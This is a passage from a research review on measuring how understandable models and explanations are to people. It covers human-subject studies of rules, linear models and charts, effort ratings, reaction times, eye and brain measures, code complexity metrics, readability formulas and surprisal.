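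In a separate study, 398 people each saw one of three explanations of a model that predicts house prices. One used only bars, one used only curves, and one used a mixture of the two that the researchers chose for its low calculated load. People read the bars and the mixture faster than the curves and remembered them better. But when they were asked how much the price would change if one factor changed, with the explanation still in front of them, people with bars made the largest errors and those with curves made the smallest. One participant who saw the mixture complained that readers had to do much of the arithmetic themselves for the bars.

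A designer who relied on reading time would therefore reject the curves, although they worked best for predicting changes. The weights also may not apply to the general public, because only 398 of the 1,858 people who attempted the study passed its chart-reading test.

### Asking a language model

A language model can also rate an explanation directly. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, compared such ratings with what people learned. Participants had to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that came closest to ruling out half of the possible locations. They then tried the same strategy on finding blockages in water pipes and searching an ordered list. Some learned only from examples, some also read explanations by language models, and others read short explanations by experts.

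Three language models, acting as judges, rated the machine-written explanations above hand-written templates that had helped people in earlier studies. Yet people who read the machine-written explanations did no better than those who had only examples. The experts' short explanations helped only learners who had started with higher scores. The judges had marked the templates down for lacking context and depth, so they may have rewarded extra material that learners then had to process.

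Ai and colleagues call these results exploratory, and the judges, which included DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, are now old. Newer models might predict learning better, but a high rating is not enough to show that they do. The trial did not test Lalor and Guo's score.

### What the scores leave out

In *A Measure Based Generalizable Approach to Understandability*, Kushwaha, Srinivasa Ragavan and Roy (2025) draw on models from cognitive science to propose six dimensions of understandability. The dimensions are meant to apply to text, program code and screens, so they are useful for checking the calculated scores.

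| Dimension | What makes something easier to understand | Scores that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual quality | Words and shapes that people take in quickly | Visual chunks, in part |
| Memory cost | Fewer elements and links to keep in mind | Lalor and Guo's score, cognitive cost |
| Pattern decodability | Patterns that take little work to find | None |
| Cohesion | Keeping together the parts that belong together | None |
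| Logical consistency | No contradictions | None |
| Semantic fit | Apt names and concepts at the expected level of generality | None |

Most of the scores focus on memory load or the number of steps. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, most of the complexity metrics that software engineers use also measure memory load. For pattern decodability, they suggest measures based on Kolmogorov complexity and on computational depth, which is related to logical depth. Description length would then be part of one of their six dimensions. They found little earlier research on how to measure semantic fit. They also say that user studies are still needed to find out whether the list of dimensions is complete and appropriate.

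A badly designed version of model C shows why the missing dimensions matter. Suppose the clinic prints the five statements on one page and their points on another, and replaces "Fell in the past year" with the code "F1". The nurse now has to turn pages and remember what the code means, but Lalor and Guo's score and the operation count stay the same, because the nurse still adds the same points and compares the total with 4. If the card were a logic program with the statements as constants, its cognitive cost would even fall, because "F1" has fewer characters.

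## What happens when people are tested on models of different size and form?

Pazzani complained in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. Researchers have since tested this in several studies. People tend to take longer to use larger models, but how a model is written can matter as much as its size.

### Rules about aliens

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiments that bear most directly on description length, which took place in 2018. Participants were tested on decision sets, collections of if-then rules that a reader can check in any order. All the rules were about aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. In the recipe version, a rule might say that an alien who is calm, or who is nodding while it is sunny, wants either spices or a mix of vegetables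 and grains. The clinical version had the same logical structure, but its rules matched symptoms with classes of drugs.

In three tasks, participants chose a food or drug that fitted the rules, checked whether a suggested one fitted, and said whether changing one fact about the alien would affect the suggestion. Lage and colleagues varied the size of the decision set (2, 5 or 10 rules, with 2 or 5 terms in each output), the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5), and how often the relevant facts appeared in the rules (2 to 5 times). They ran six experiments, one for each kind of complexity in each version, and recruited 150 people online for each. Of these 900 people, they analysed the 367 who passed a practice test and did not seem distracted.

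| Change to the rules | Extra seconds per question, clinical | Extra seconds per question, recipe |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 1.9 (not significant) | 0.9 (not significant) |

Going from two rules to ten therefore added eight or nine seconds, while going from one concept to five added about 24. According to the paper's text, the effects of size were significant only in the recipe version, but its table shows the opposite. This discrepancy matters little because the estimates are similar in both versions.

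None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think the difficulty showed up as extra time because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed. The task did affect accuracy, with people making more mistakes when they had to judge the effect of a change than when they only had to find an output that fitted.

Each extra concept added a step of reasoning, because participants had to work through every concept to reach the answer. An extra rule mostly gave them more to scan, since they could skip rules that didn't apply to their alien. The table therefore doesn't show that a concept is inherently five or six times as hard as a rule.

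### The cost of a definition

Lage and colleagues also compared two ways of presenting the same concepts. In the explicit format, a separate line gave the concept a name, and the rules used that name. In the implicit format, the rules spelled the concept out each time. People took longer with the names, by 13 seconds in the clinical version and 8 seconds in the recipe version, although the researchers had expected the names to save time.

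This matters for any measure based on length, because a definition can shorten a text and still make it slower to use. Suppose two rules contain the phrase "calm or nodding and sunny". Writing it out twice takes ten words. Defining it with "Zorp means calm or nodding and sunny" and then using "zorp" twice takes nine, but the reader has to find the definition, check whether it applies, and return to the rule without losing track of the question. Lage and colleagues suggest that the extra lines made the rules harder to scan, or that people prefer to settle the answer in one long line, but they didn't test either explanation.

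The result may not hold for definitions that people use often, because each named concept appeared only twice in the rules and participants had no time to get used to it. A nurse who has used the word "solos" for a month no longer looks it up. Lage and colleagues call for tests with more familiar concepts and more frequent use, and they cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made people faster. Novices also understood sorting better after learning to merge lists, which suggests that a new concept can help once people have learned it. A word count includes a definition only once, but a reader may spend effort on it at every use until they remember it.

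### More features and visible workings

Everyone in the alien experiments could see the rules. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) also tested whether seeing a model's workings helps. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only the predictions. The two models made the same predictions for typical apartments, so only the presentation differed.

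After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Their average errors were:

| | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | $132,000 | $206,000 |
| Eight features | $261,000 | $239,000 |

Showing people the model's weights helped a lot when there were two, but not at all when there were eight. Participants who saw the eight-feature model's weights and features on the screen could have calculated its answer exactly. Yet they had the largest average error of the four groups, larger even than that of people who had to learn from examples, as in Popowski and colleagues' study of ranking algorithms. A second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels gave the same pattern. Here description length and cognitive effort agree, since an eight-term sum is both longer to write down and harder to work out than a two-term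 sum.

People who could predict the model better did not make better decisions. On typical apartments, people who saw the two-feature model's weights followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, although both groups would have done better by accepting its predictions. The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, its price was far too high. People who could see the weights, and so could have noticed the reason, corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The average estimate was $1.48 million among people who saw two weights and $1.25 million among people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights.

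Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and visible weights no longer made them worse at correcting the model's price. In the fourth, a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms to some participants. Visible weights made people worse at correcting the price only if they did not see the message. These results fit the explanation, but the researchers didn't measure attention or cognitive load, and a direct warning would probably help people regardless of why they had missed the problem.

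The participants were laypeople using one linear model in one city, and doctors or loan officers might behave differently. Participants with the two-feature model could also see six features that it ignored, which may have made it look crude. Still, the models' ranking in the first experiment depended on the comprehension test. The model with two visible weights came first when people had to predict its output and last when they had to correct its mistake.

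### Tables, trees and lists

Layout can also affect how easy the same rules are to use. Lage and colleagues tried several layouts in pilot studies, and according to their fuller report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), participants seemed to find rules easier to follow as separate lines than as paragraphs. Prose may therefore be a poor format for a description that people have to apply, even if the number of words is about the same.

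*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared these three common formats. A decision table lists combinations of conditions next to their outcomes, so a reader can look up a case without following branches. Inexperienced users working on credit decisions were more accurate with tables than with the other formats, and also preferred them. But a 1992 study by Subramanian and colleagues found that people preferred trees to tables in games. The two results don't directly conflict, because the tasks differed and liking a format is not the same as using it correctly. *RuleMatrix* (2018), which presents a tool for displaying rules, notes that there is no consensus on the best format.

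Whether rules are ordered has a clearer effect. In a decision list, each rule after the first begins with "else if", so the fourth rule applies only when the first three do not. In a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues, students were faster and more accurate at describing which cases led to which answers when they used independent rules than when they used a decision list. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a survey sent to 70 undergraduates, who used models from five rule-learning methods to make predictions. They were least accurate with the only method that produced an ordered list. The models also differed in size and content, so the order may not be the only reason.

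"Else if" can make the list shorter, because a later rule doesn't have to repeat that the earlier ones failed. But the reader then has to remember that they failed.

Research on decision trees also casts doubt on size as a measure of comprehensibility. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, Piltaver and colleagues (2016) argue that most learning algorithms either ignore comprehensibility or reduce it to complexity, and that this can produce trees that are neither accurate nor comprehensible. They varied the structure of the trees and timed people on tasks such as classifying a case and explaining a classification.

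Some studies, including one by Allahyari and Lavesson in 2011, have even found that people consider larger models more understandable. This may be because the small decision trees in that study conflicted with what participants already knew. Someone who thinks a tree leaves out an obvious factor may call it hard to understand when they mean that they don't believe it.

### Counting the bends in a curve

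The curves of a generalised additive model can be smooth or very jagged, but those in the COGAM study were too alike to show whether extra bends add to cognitive load. For *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) chose 144 curves that varied widely. Their 57 participants, who had all passed a short test of reading line graphs, rated the mental effort each curve required from 1 (very, very low) to 9 (very, very high).

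The best predictor of these ratings was the number of kinks, meaning the peaks and troughs in the curve:

rating = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + kinks)

The formula predicts a rating of 3.9 for a curve with 4 kinks, 4.4 for one with 6, and 7.1 for one with 50. It accounts for 86% of the variation in the average ratings. The length of the drawn line, the closest equivalent here to the length of a text, accounts for 69% after the same logarithmic adjustment. But length did well when participants chose the more demanding of two curves. They chose the one with the longer line 78% of the time and the one with more kinks 75% of the time. In another 9% of choices, both curves had the same number of kinks.

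According to the formula, the first kink adds almost a full point to the rating, while the twelfth adds only about a tenth of a point. Lalor and Guo assume the opposite, that load grows exponentially with each interacting element. The two may be compatible, because people can look at the kinks in a curve one after another but have to think about interacting elements together. The scale also stops at 9, so very jagged curves can't score much higher than moderately jagged ones.

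The 86% applies to averages of at least 12 ratings for each curve. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between people, so the formula would predict an individual's rating much less well. Kruschel and colleagues removed the labels that would have told participants what the curves were about. With labels, a doctor might find a jagged curve easy if each bend corresponded to a known medical threshold. The ratings measure how demanding the curves felt rather than whether people understood them, although a preliminary analysis found that more people misread values from curves with higher predicted ratings.

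### Comprehension and liking

People may prefer a model that they find harder to use. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people about the plausibility of rules that a computer had learned from data. They define plausibility as how readily someone accepts a rule as an explanation, as distinct from being able to apply it. They found no evidence that people preferred shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas people slightly preferred longer ones.

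One explanation they consider is the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge two things together as more likely than one of them alone. "Patients who fell in the past year and have poor eyesight are at risk" may sound more convincing than "Patients who fell in the past year are at risk", because poor eyesight helps the reader picture how a fall might happen. But the longer rule takes more work to check and covers fewer patients. Conversely, "Tomorrow's temperature will be about the same as today's" is easy to apply, but few people would accept it as an explanation of a weather forecast.

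Lage and colleagues cite a 2007 study by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo as finding that people prefer explanations that are both simple and highly probable. Lombrozo studied explanations of what caused something, while Fürnkranz and colleagues asked about rules that link features to an outcome, so people may want few causes but plenty of supporting detail.

Liking an explanation can also lead people to use it badly. In a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues, overly detailed explanations increased people's trust in the system but made them rely on it too much. People given short explanations or none avoided over-reliance but trusted the system less. A designer who chose between these explanations by trust alone would pick the detailed ones.

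### Easy to read and easy to misread

An explanation can be so easy to follow that readers don't notice what it leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of a model that predicts disease risk. For each one, participants marked two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement but not the second, so the right answer to the second was always "cannot infer".

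For example, one explanation was a bar chart of how much each input mattered to the model overall. People could see from it that glucose was the most important input, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise or lower the predicted risk, because the bars didn't show the direction of each input's effect.

| Explanation | Correct on what it showed | Correct on what it left out |
|---|---|---|
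| Chart of how the prediction changes with two inputs | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of each input's importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Smallest change that would alter the result | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the coefficients of the study's regression. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so for most of the explanations people did worse than chance on questions about what was missing. They drew conclusions that the explanation didn't support, rather than just being unsure. With decision trees, for instance, they tended to assume that the first question used the most important input, which isn't necessarily so.

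Xuan and colleagues conclude that the more comprehensible explanations were also more misleading, but the evidence is mixed. People recognised the limits of the "smallest change" explanation significantly more often than those of the other three. However, the two easiest explanations did not differ significantly on this measure from the model itself, which people found much harder to understand. Each explanation was also tested with its own statements, and some may have been trickier than others. There is much stronger evidence that understanding what an explanation shows doesn't protect people from misreading the rest. Participants who did well on the first kind of statement did no better on the second.

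Confidence was a good sign of understanding only for what the explanations showed. On questions about that information, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered wrongly, for all four explanations. On questions about what was left out, those who answered wrongly were more confident, but the difference was significant only for the bar chart and the model itself.

Asking people whether they understand a model is a poor substitute for testing them. Participants rated the two charts easiest to understand, but recognised the gaps in those explanations least often. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their first experiment, where people said they were slightly more confident in the model with two visible weights but didn't follow it any more closely.

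Self-reports may be more reliable for effort. In the alien experiments, the changes that made people slower generally also made them rate the task as harder. But Lage and colleagues warn that participants earned a fixed fee, so slow questions lowered their hourly pay and may have annoyed them for that reason. A study could still use ratings to measure effort if it tests understanding separately and includes some questions whose correct answer is "the description doesn't say."

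## How do comprehension researchers measure mental effort?

Researchers can't observe mental effort directly, so they infer it from something they can record, such as a slow answer, a high rating or a wider pupil. Most of the experiments described so far relied on time, accuracy and ratings. Researchers who study how people read text and program code use these measures too, along with several others, and the results often conflict.

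### Time and accuracy

Researchers who measure effort by how long a person takes to answer assume that the person works steadily and takes longer only because the task demands more. This assumption fails when someone daydreams for a minute, which looks like hard work, or gives up after ten seconds, which looks like finding the task easy.

Response time also depends on time pressure. In *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load*, Liu, Chiossi and colleagues (2026) asked 29 people 48 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a 15-second countdown on the screen. On difficult questions, the countdown cut the average response time from 17.1 to 12.0 seconds, but accuracy barely changed, from 52% to 51%. If we judged by time alone, difficult questions with a countdown would seem easier than easy questions without one, which took 13.5 seconds.

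Accuracy shows whether people understood, but not how much effort they needed. People can make up for harder material by working longer, as they probably did in the alien experiments. Accuracy also depends on how hard the questions are. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which adult native speakers read some texts much more easily than others but scored about the same on comprehension tests.

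### Ratings

The simplest way to measure mental effort is to ask people about it. On the nine-point Paas scale, named after the educational psychologist Fred Paas, people rate how much mental effort they have just invested. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) has separate ratings for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, which researchers often average. Both questionnaires rely on people noticing how hard they are working and remembering it afterwards. They also rely on a given rating meaning about the same to everyone.

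The wording of a rating question matters, because a task can be difficult without the person putting much effort into it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) analysed 55 computer science students who wrote three short programs, each harder than the last. Some students could use ChatGPT and the others could use an ordinary web search. Both groups rated their effort on the first program at about 2.9 out of 9. By the third, the average was 5.2 without ChatGPT and 4.0 with it. The groups' ratings of difficulty did not diverge significantly, so asking only about difficulty would have missed the difference in effort.

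Low effort did not indicate good understanding here. The students with ChatGPT produced better programs (89% against 69%) but remembered less about them, scoring 41% on a quiz immediately afterwards while the others scored 53%. People may report little effort because the material is clear or because a tool did the work for them.

### Mental efficiency

Paas and colleagues developed a score called mental efficiency that combines effort with performance:

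E = (z_P − z_R) / √2

Here z_P is a group's performance and z_R is its rated effort, both in standard deviations above or below the study's average. A positive score means the group performed better than we would expect from its effort. Dividing by √2 makes the score equal to the distance from the group's point to the line z_P = z_R on a graph of performance against effort.

Suppose a study compares four ways of presenting model C, the clinic's points card, and gets the invented results below. Across all participants, the average score is 70% correct, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the average effort rating is 5, with a standard deviation of 2.

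| Presentation | Correct | Effort | z_P | z_R | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points card | 80% | 4 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.06 |
| Paragraph of prose | 80% | 8 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.35 |
| One-line summary | 60% | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Program code | 60% | 5 | −1 | 0 | −0.71 |

The card and the paragraph lead to equally accurate answers, but the card takes much less effort, so it scores higher. The one-line summary also scores higher than the paragraph, although its readers make twice as many mistakes. A presentation that took a lot of effort and produced excellent answers could also score 0, so the score should always be reported with the effort and accuracy figures. The score also depends on the other presentations in the study, so adding a fifth, terrible one would raise the scores of the other four.

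*Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) compared the mental effort needed to use different explanations of a neural network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The study recruited 271 medical students and analysed responses from 246. Each student diagnosed one X-ray without an explanation and one with each of five types of explanation, then rated the effort from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Median effort | Correct | Average seconds | Mental efficiency |
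|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the image mattered | 2 | 87% | 34.5 | 0.34 |
| Why the network did not give the other answer | 3 | 81% | 38.9 | 0.23 |
| Similar images | 4 | 68% | 60.1 | −0.08 |
| What change would alter the answer | 5 | 65% | 49.8 | −0.11 |
| How the network works overall | 5 | 55% | 51.7 | −0.15 |
| None | 6 | 49% | 72.6 | −0.34 |

Herm's version of the formula also includes time, apparently by multiplying standardised accuracy by standardised speed before subtracting effort. That would be a strange choice, because the product of two negative scores is positive, so someone slow and inaccurate could get the same credit as someone fast and accurate. The top and bottom of the ranking don't depend on the formula, because marking the important parts of the image came first on effort, accuracy and time separately, and having no explanation came last on all three.

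The results are better evidence about diagnosis than about understanding. The students had to decide whether the patient was ill, not predict the network's output. They could therefore do well by looking where the explanation pointed, without knowing how the network reached its answer. Each type of explanation was also shown with only two X-rays, one healthy and one infected. A physician checked that the tasks were equally difficult, but some of the differences may still come from the images.

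### A second task at the same time

Researchers can also measure load by timing how quickly people respond to a signal, a very simple second task they do alongside the main one. This assumes that both tasks draw on the same limited capacity, so people respond more slowly when the main task takes up more of it.

White, Rose and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* to study how AI help affects people trying to understand code. Their 20 participants were computer science students, mostly with a few years of Java experience or less. Each student studied six Java programs of about 30, 45 or 70 lines, for two and a half to six minutes each. For three of the programs, they could ask Google's Gemini chatbot any question. After studying each program, they answered four multiple-choice questions about it without the chatbot.

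While students studied and took the quiz, a small motor on their shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and each time they pressed a button attached to their thumb. After each quiz, they filled in the NASA-TLX and answered one question about how easy the task had been. White and colleagues discarded responses made while students were typing, since typing interferes with pressing the button, and analysed the remaining 8,048 reaction times.

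| Measure | Result with AI help, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Reaction time overall | 11.2% slower |
| Reaction time while studying the code | 12.7% slower |
| Reaction time during the quiz | 6.9% slower |
| NASA-TLX rating | No significant difference |
| Rating of ease | No significant difference |
| Quiz score out of 4 | 3.22, compared with 3.23 |

Reaction times were slower with AI help for short, medium and long programs, and the students' experience with Java made no significant difference. White and colleagues conclude that the students did not notice how much effort they were making. They think the chatbot created extra work because the students had to write prompts, read long replies and check them against the code. One student complained of missing vital information while reading the AI's "excessive and incomprehensive writing".

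The slower responses during the quiz are harder to explain, because the chatbot was no longer available. White and colleagues suggest that students who had relied on it had a weaker mental model of the code, so they had to work harder to answer the questions. About a quarter of the students did read the AI's explanations instead of the code. But the study didn't test this hypothesis, and the quiz was too easy to reveal gaps in understanding, since students got full marks on about half the programs.

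The evidence that load rose is stronger than the evidence that students failed to notice. Each student filled in each questionnaire only six times, giving 120 ratings per questionnaire compared with 8,048 reaction times, so the study could have missed a modest difference in the ratings. The students also gave their ratings after the quiz, several minutes after they had last used the chatbot. Despite the paper's title, they did not rate the tasks as significantly easier with AI help. The statistical model for reaction times allowed for some students being slower than others overall, but not for AI help slowing some students more than others. With only 20 students, it may therefore overstate how certain the reaction-time result is.

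Even so, the conclusion depends on the measure, because a researcher with only the quiz scores and ratings would have reported that AI help made no difference. The reaction times reflect everything the student was doing, including switching between two screens, so they don't show that the code itself became harder to understand.

In Bergh and Vassar's study, by contrast, students with AI help reported less effort. The tasks differed. Bergh and Vassar's students had to write programs, and about half of those with ChatGPT pasted in the instructions and accepted its solution, while White and colleagues' students still had to understand the code well enough to pass a quiz on their own.

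### Eyes

An eye tracker records, many times a second, where a person is looking. A reader's eyes pause briefly on one word and then jump to another, skipping some words and sometimes going back. Researchers treat longer pauses, fewer skipped words and more backward jumps as signs of difficulty.

Gruteke Klein and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 638 adults reading news articles, either in their original form or simplified by language teachers. Readers spent less time looking at each word in the simplified versions, by 12 milliseconds for native English speakers and 32 milliseconds for others. These effects are small and only show up clearly in averages over many readers. Only 42% of the native speakers read the simplified versions significantly faster. Eye movements can also be a misleading measure of effort, because people look longer at things that interest them, and their reading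 habits and knowledge of the topic vary.

Pupils widen when people think hard, so researchers often measure effort by how much a pupil's diameter changes from its resting value. But pupils also respond to light and emotion. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, pupil size would mostly have measured stress instead of effort, because pupils were wider on questions that people rated as stressful but not on questions that were harder, whether by test norms or by people's own ratings.

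Bergh and Vassar found that students reported more effort on the second and third programs than on the first, but their pupils were almost a tenth of a millimetre smaller. Everybody wrote the programs in the same order, and the researchers measured baseline pupil size only once, at the start, so the pupils may have shrunk simply because the session went on. The researchers also had to discard about a fifth of the pupil measurements and two thirds of the heart-rate measurements because of equipment problems.

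### The brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) shows changes in blood oxygen across the brain, which researchers use as a sign of which parts are working. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023), a paper on how to define and study the understanding of code, describes the first fMRI experiment in which people had to understand programs. Several areas of their brains became more active. Other researchers use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. According to *CogAdapt* (2026), some studies of programmers now combine brain measurements with eye tracking, which helps link a rise in effort to the code the person was reading.

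A cheaper method shines near-infrared light through the forehead and estimates blood oxygen from the light that comes back. In *Beyond Cognitive Load*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2025) used it on 16 graduate students who were answering quiz questions about simple networks of points and lines. They calculated efficiency much as Paas did, but with the oxygen measurement in place of a rating. They also calculated a second score, involvement, meant to identify people who are deeply engaged. This score helps because an efficiency of 0 can mean either hard work with good results or little work with poor ones.

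Sharmin and colleagues also trained a program to predict quiz scores from the brain signals. Efficiency scores based on these predictions were nearly identical to those based on the real quiz scores, which they take as a sign that their measure is well grounded in brain signals. But both sets of efficiency scores are calculated from the same oxygen measurement, so they would agree somewhat even if the predictions were poor.

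Brain measurements don't depend on people judging their own effort correctly, but researchers have to assume what the brain activity means. The same area may become active because someone is concentrating, or because they are anxious or trying to ignore the noise of the scanner. The equipment also limits most studies to a few people and short tasks.

### What people will give up to avoid a task

Economists often measure how much people dislike something by how much they will pay to avoid it, and psychologists have applied the same idea to mental effort. In an effort-discounting experiment, a person chooses between a demanding task for a fixed payment and an easier task for a smaller payment. The experimenter adjusts the smaller payment until the person no longer prefers either option.

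For example, the demanding task could be working out ten answers from model A, the halve-or-triple rule, for $5, and the easier task could be looking up ten answers in model B's table. If someone is equally happy to do the look-ups for $3, avoiding model A is worth $2 to them, or 40% of the payment. This measure is harder to fake than a rating because an exaggerated answer costs the person money.

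The method assumes that effort is the only difference between the tasks that matters to the person. A keen mathematician might choose model A even for less money, and someone else might avoid it because they find it boring. If the payment depends on correct answers, people may also avoid the harder task because they expect to fail. $2 means less to a wealthy person than to a student, so comparing one person's choices across several tasks is safer than comparing different people's choices.

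### Code metrics and the people who read the code

Software companies rarely have time to test whether people understand each new piece of code, so they rely on metrics that a program can calculate. In 2017, the company SonarSource introduced Cognitive Complexity, a metric designed to reflect how hard code is to understand. It adds a point for each break in the straight-line order of a program, such as a loop or a condition, and extra points when one is nested inside another. A loop containing a condition scores 3, while a simple choice among three options scores 1. An older metric, Cyclomatic Complexity, counts branches regardless of nesting, so it gives the loop 2 and the three-way choice 3.

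Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, collected data from ten earlier studies, with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 individual evaluations. If the Cognitive Complexity metric works, code with a higher score should take longer to understand, lead to fewer correct answers and be rated less understandable.

| What the studies measured | Pieces of code | Average correlation with the metric | Range |
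|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of understandability | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and correctness combined | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain activity | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

The metric predicts time fairly well, ratings weakly and correctness hardly at all. Muñoz Barón and colleagues think people probably took longer on hard code because they kept working until they were confident of their answers. They also warn that nobody knows how closely these measures are related. These correlations, like those for the ratings of jagged curves, are for averages and would be lower for individual programmers.

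Older metrics did much worse. Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 of them, including measures of the code, its documentation and the programmer's experience, and concluded that none captured understandability. According to Muñoz Barón and colleagues, only one of the 121 correlated with time, at 0.11, and only eight with ratings, the strongest at −0.13. Trockman and colleagues later reanalyzed the same data and found that combinations of code features had a small but significant correlation with understanding.

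The brain data in the table come from an fMRI study by Peitek and colleagues, in which 16 students worked out what 12 short programs would output. The researchers used reduced activity in certain brain areas as a sign of concentration. Students seemed to concentrate harder on programs with more operators and operands, or with more links between values calculated at different points. The number of lines had the weakest connection with concentration, and programs with higher Cyclomatic Complexity seemed to require less of it. Peitek and colleagues caution that the study had too few students and programs to be sure of these results.

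A metric may also predict performance on some tasks but not others. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe a study in which Kasto and colleagues examined a programming exam for beginners. Some metrics correlated with how well students could work out a program's output by hand, but none correlated significantly with how well they could explain in plain English what the program did.

### Readability formulas

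For ordinary text, the most widely used metrics are readability formulas, which usually combine the length of words with the length of sentences. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The rule for model A, "halve the number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add one", has 13 words and 18 syllables. The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives it a grade level of 5.07 + 16.34 − 15.59 = 5.8, so a child of about eleven should be able to read it. That may well be right, but the formula doesn't measure how hard it is to apply the rule to 27.

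The formulas are also poor at measuring how easily people read. Gruteke Klein and colleagues compared the two versions of each of their 162 paragraphs. They reasoned that a good readability score should improve most for the paragraphs whose reading ease improved most. Six traditional formulas and two commercial systems used in education predicted the improvement in reading ease poorly, as did language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5. The average length, frequency and predictability of the words generally predicted it better. Measures based on how much of a sentence's structure a reader has to keep in memory did not predict it significantly in most cases.

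This is partly because researchers fitted the traditional formulas to scores on comprehension tests, not to how smoothly people read. The formulas also seem to respond to a text's topic. They did better in Gruteke Klein and colleagues' comparisons of texts about different things than in comparisons of two versions of the same text. The study covered only adults reading news in English, so the formulas might work better for children, the readers schools have in mind.

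*Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (Ehara, 2026) relates the numbers in the Flesch-Kincaid formula to surprisal, the number of bits a word adds to a text's length under a language model. Ehara began with a simpler version of surprisal that depends only on how common the word is. If sentence length stays the same, a text moves up one grade when it gains 0.085 (1/11.8) syllables per word. In English, each extra syllable goes with about 3.1 more bits of surprisal, so one grade corresponds to 0.26 bits per word. Children's vocabulary expands towards rarer words at a similar rate, about 0.23 bits a year, so the formula's word-length term is roughly a scale of vocabulary.

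The sentence-length term doesn't fit this interpretation. If the formula measured a sentence's total surprisal, each extra word would add about 2.3 grades instead of 0.39. Ehara's calculation shows what the formula would mean as a measure of surprisal, but it doesn't test whether the formula predicts anyone's effort.

### Predictable words

Surprisal predicts reading time much better when it takes context into account. After "fell in the past", most readers expect "year" and pass over it quickly, but they would slow down at "hypnotics". According to *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026), Wilcox and colleagues found in 2023 that surprisal predicts reading times in eleven languages. In 2024, Shain and colleagues analysed more than 2.2 million data points from English readers and found that the relationship is linear, so each additional bit of surprisal adds about the same amount of reading time.

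A linear relationship gives description length in bits a direct connection to effort. If a word with s bits of surprisal takes a + b × s milliseconds to read, the time for a whole text is:

time = a × (number of words) + b × (number of bits)

If two texts have the same number of words, the one with fewer bits should be quicker to read. The equation covers reading a text, but not applying the rule that the text describes.

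Surprisal also underestimates some difficulties within a sentence. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", most readers take "raced" as the main verb and have to start again when they reach "fell". *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) cites earlier work in which surprisal correctly predicted that readers would slow down at sentences like this, but consistently underestimated by how much. Much of what surprisal explains may also just be that common words are quick to read, according to research cited in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026).

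The choice of language model also affects how well bit counts match reading times. Larger models predict text better, but their bit counts generally fit reading times less well. One explanation in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) is that large models have learned to predict rare words that still surprise people. For example, a capable model may assign few bits to the name of an obscure drug that makes most readers stop. The model that gives a text its shortest description can therefore underestimate the effort of reading it.

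Gruteke Klein and colleagues calculated surprisal with 32 language models, from 70 million to 13 billion parameters. When they compared different texts, the models that were worse at predicting words were clearly better at predicting reading ease. The choice of model made much less difference when they compared original paragraphs with simplified versions of the same paragraphs.

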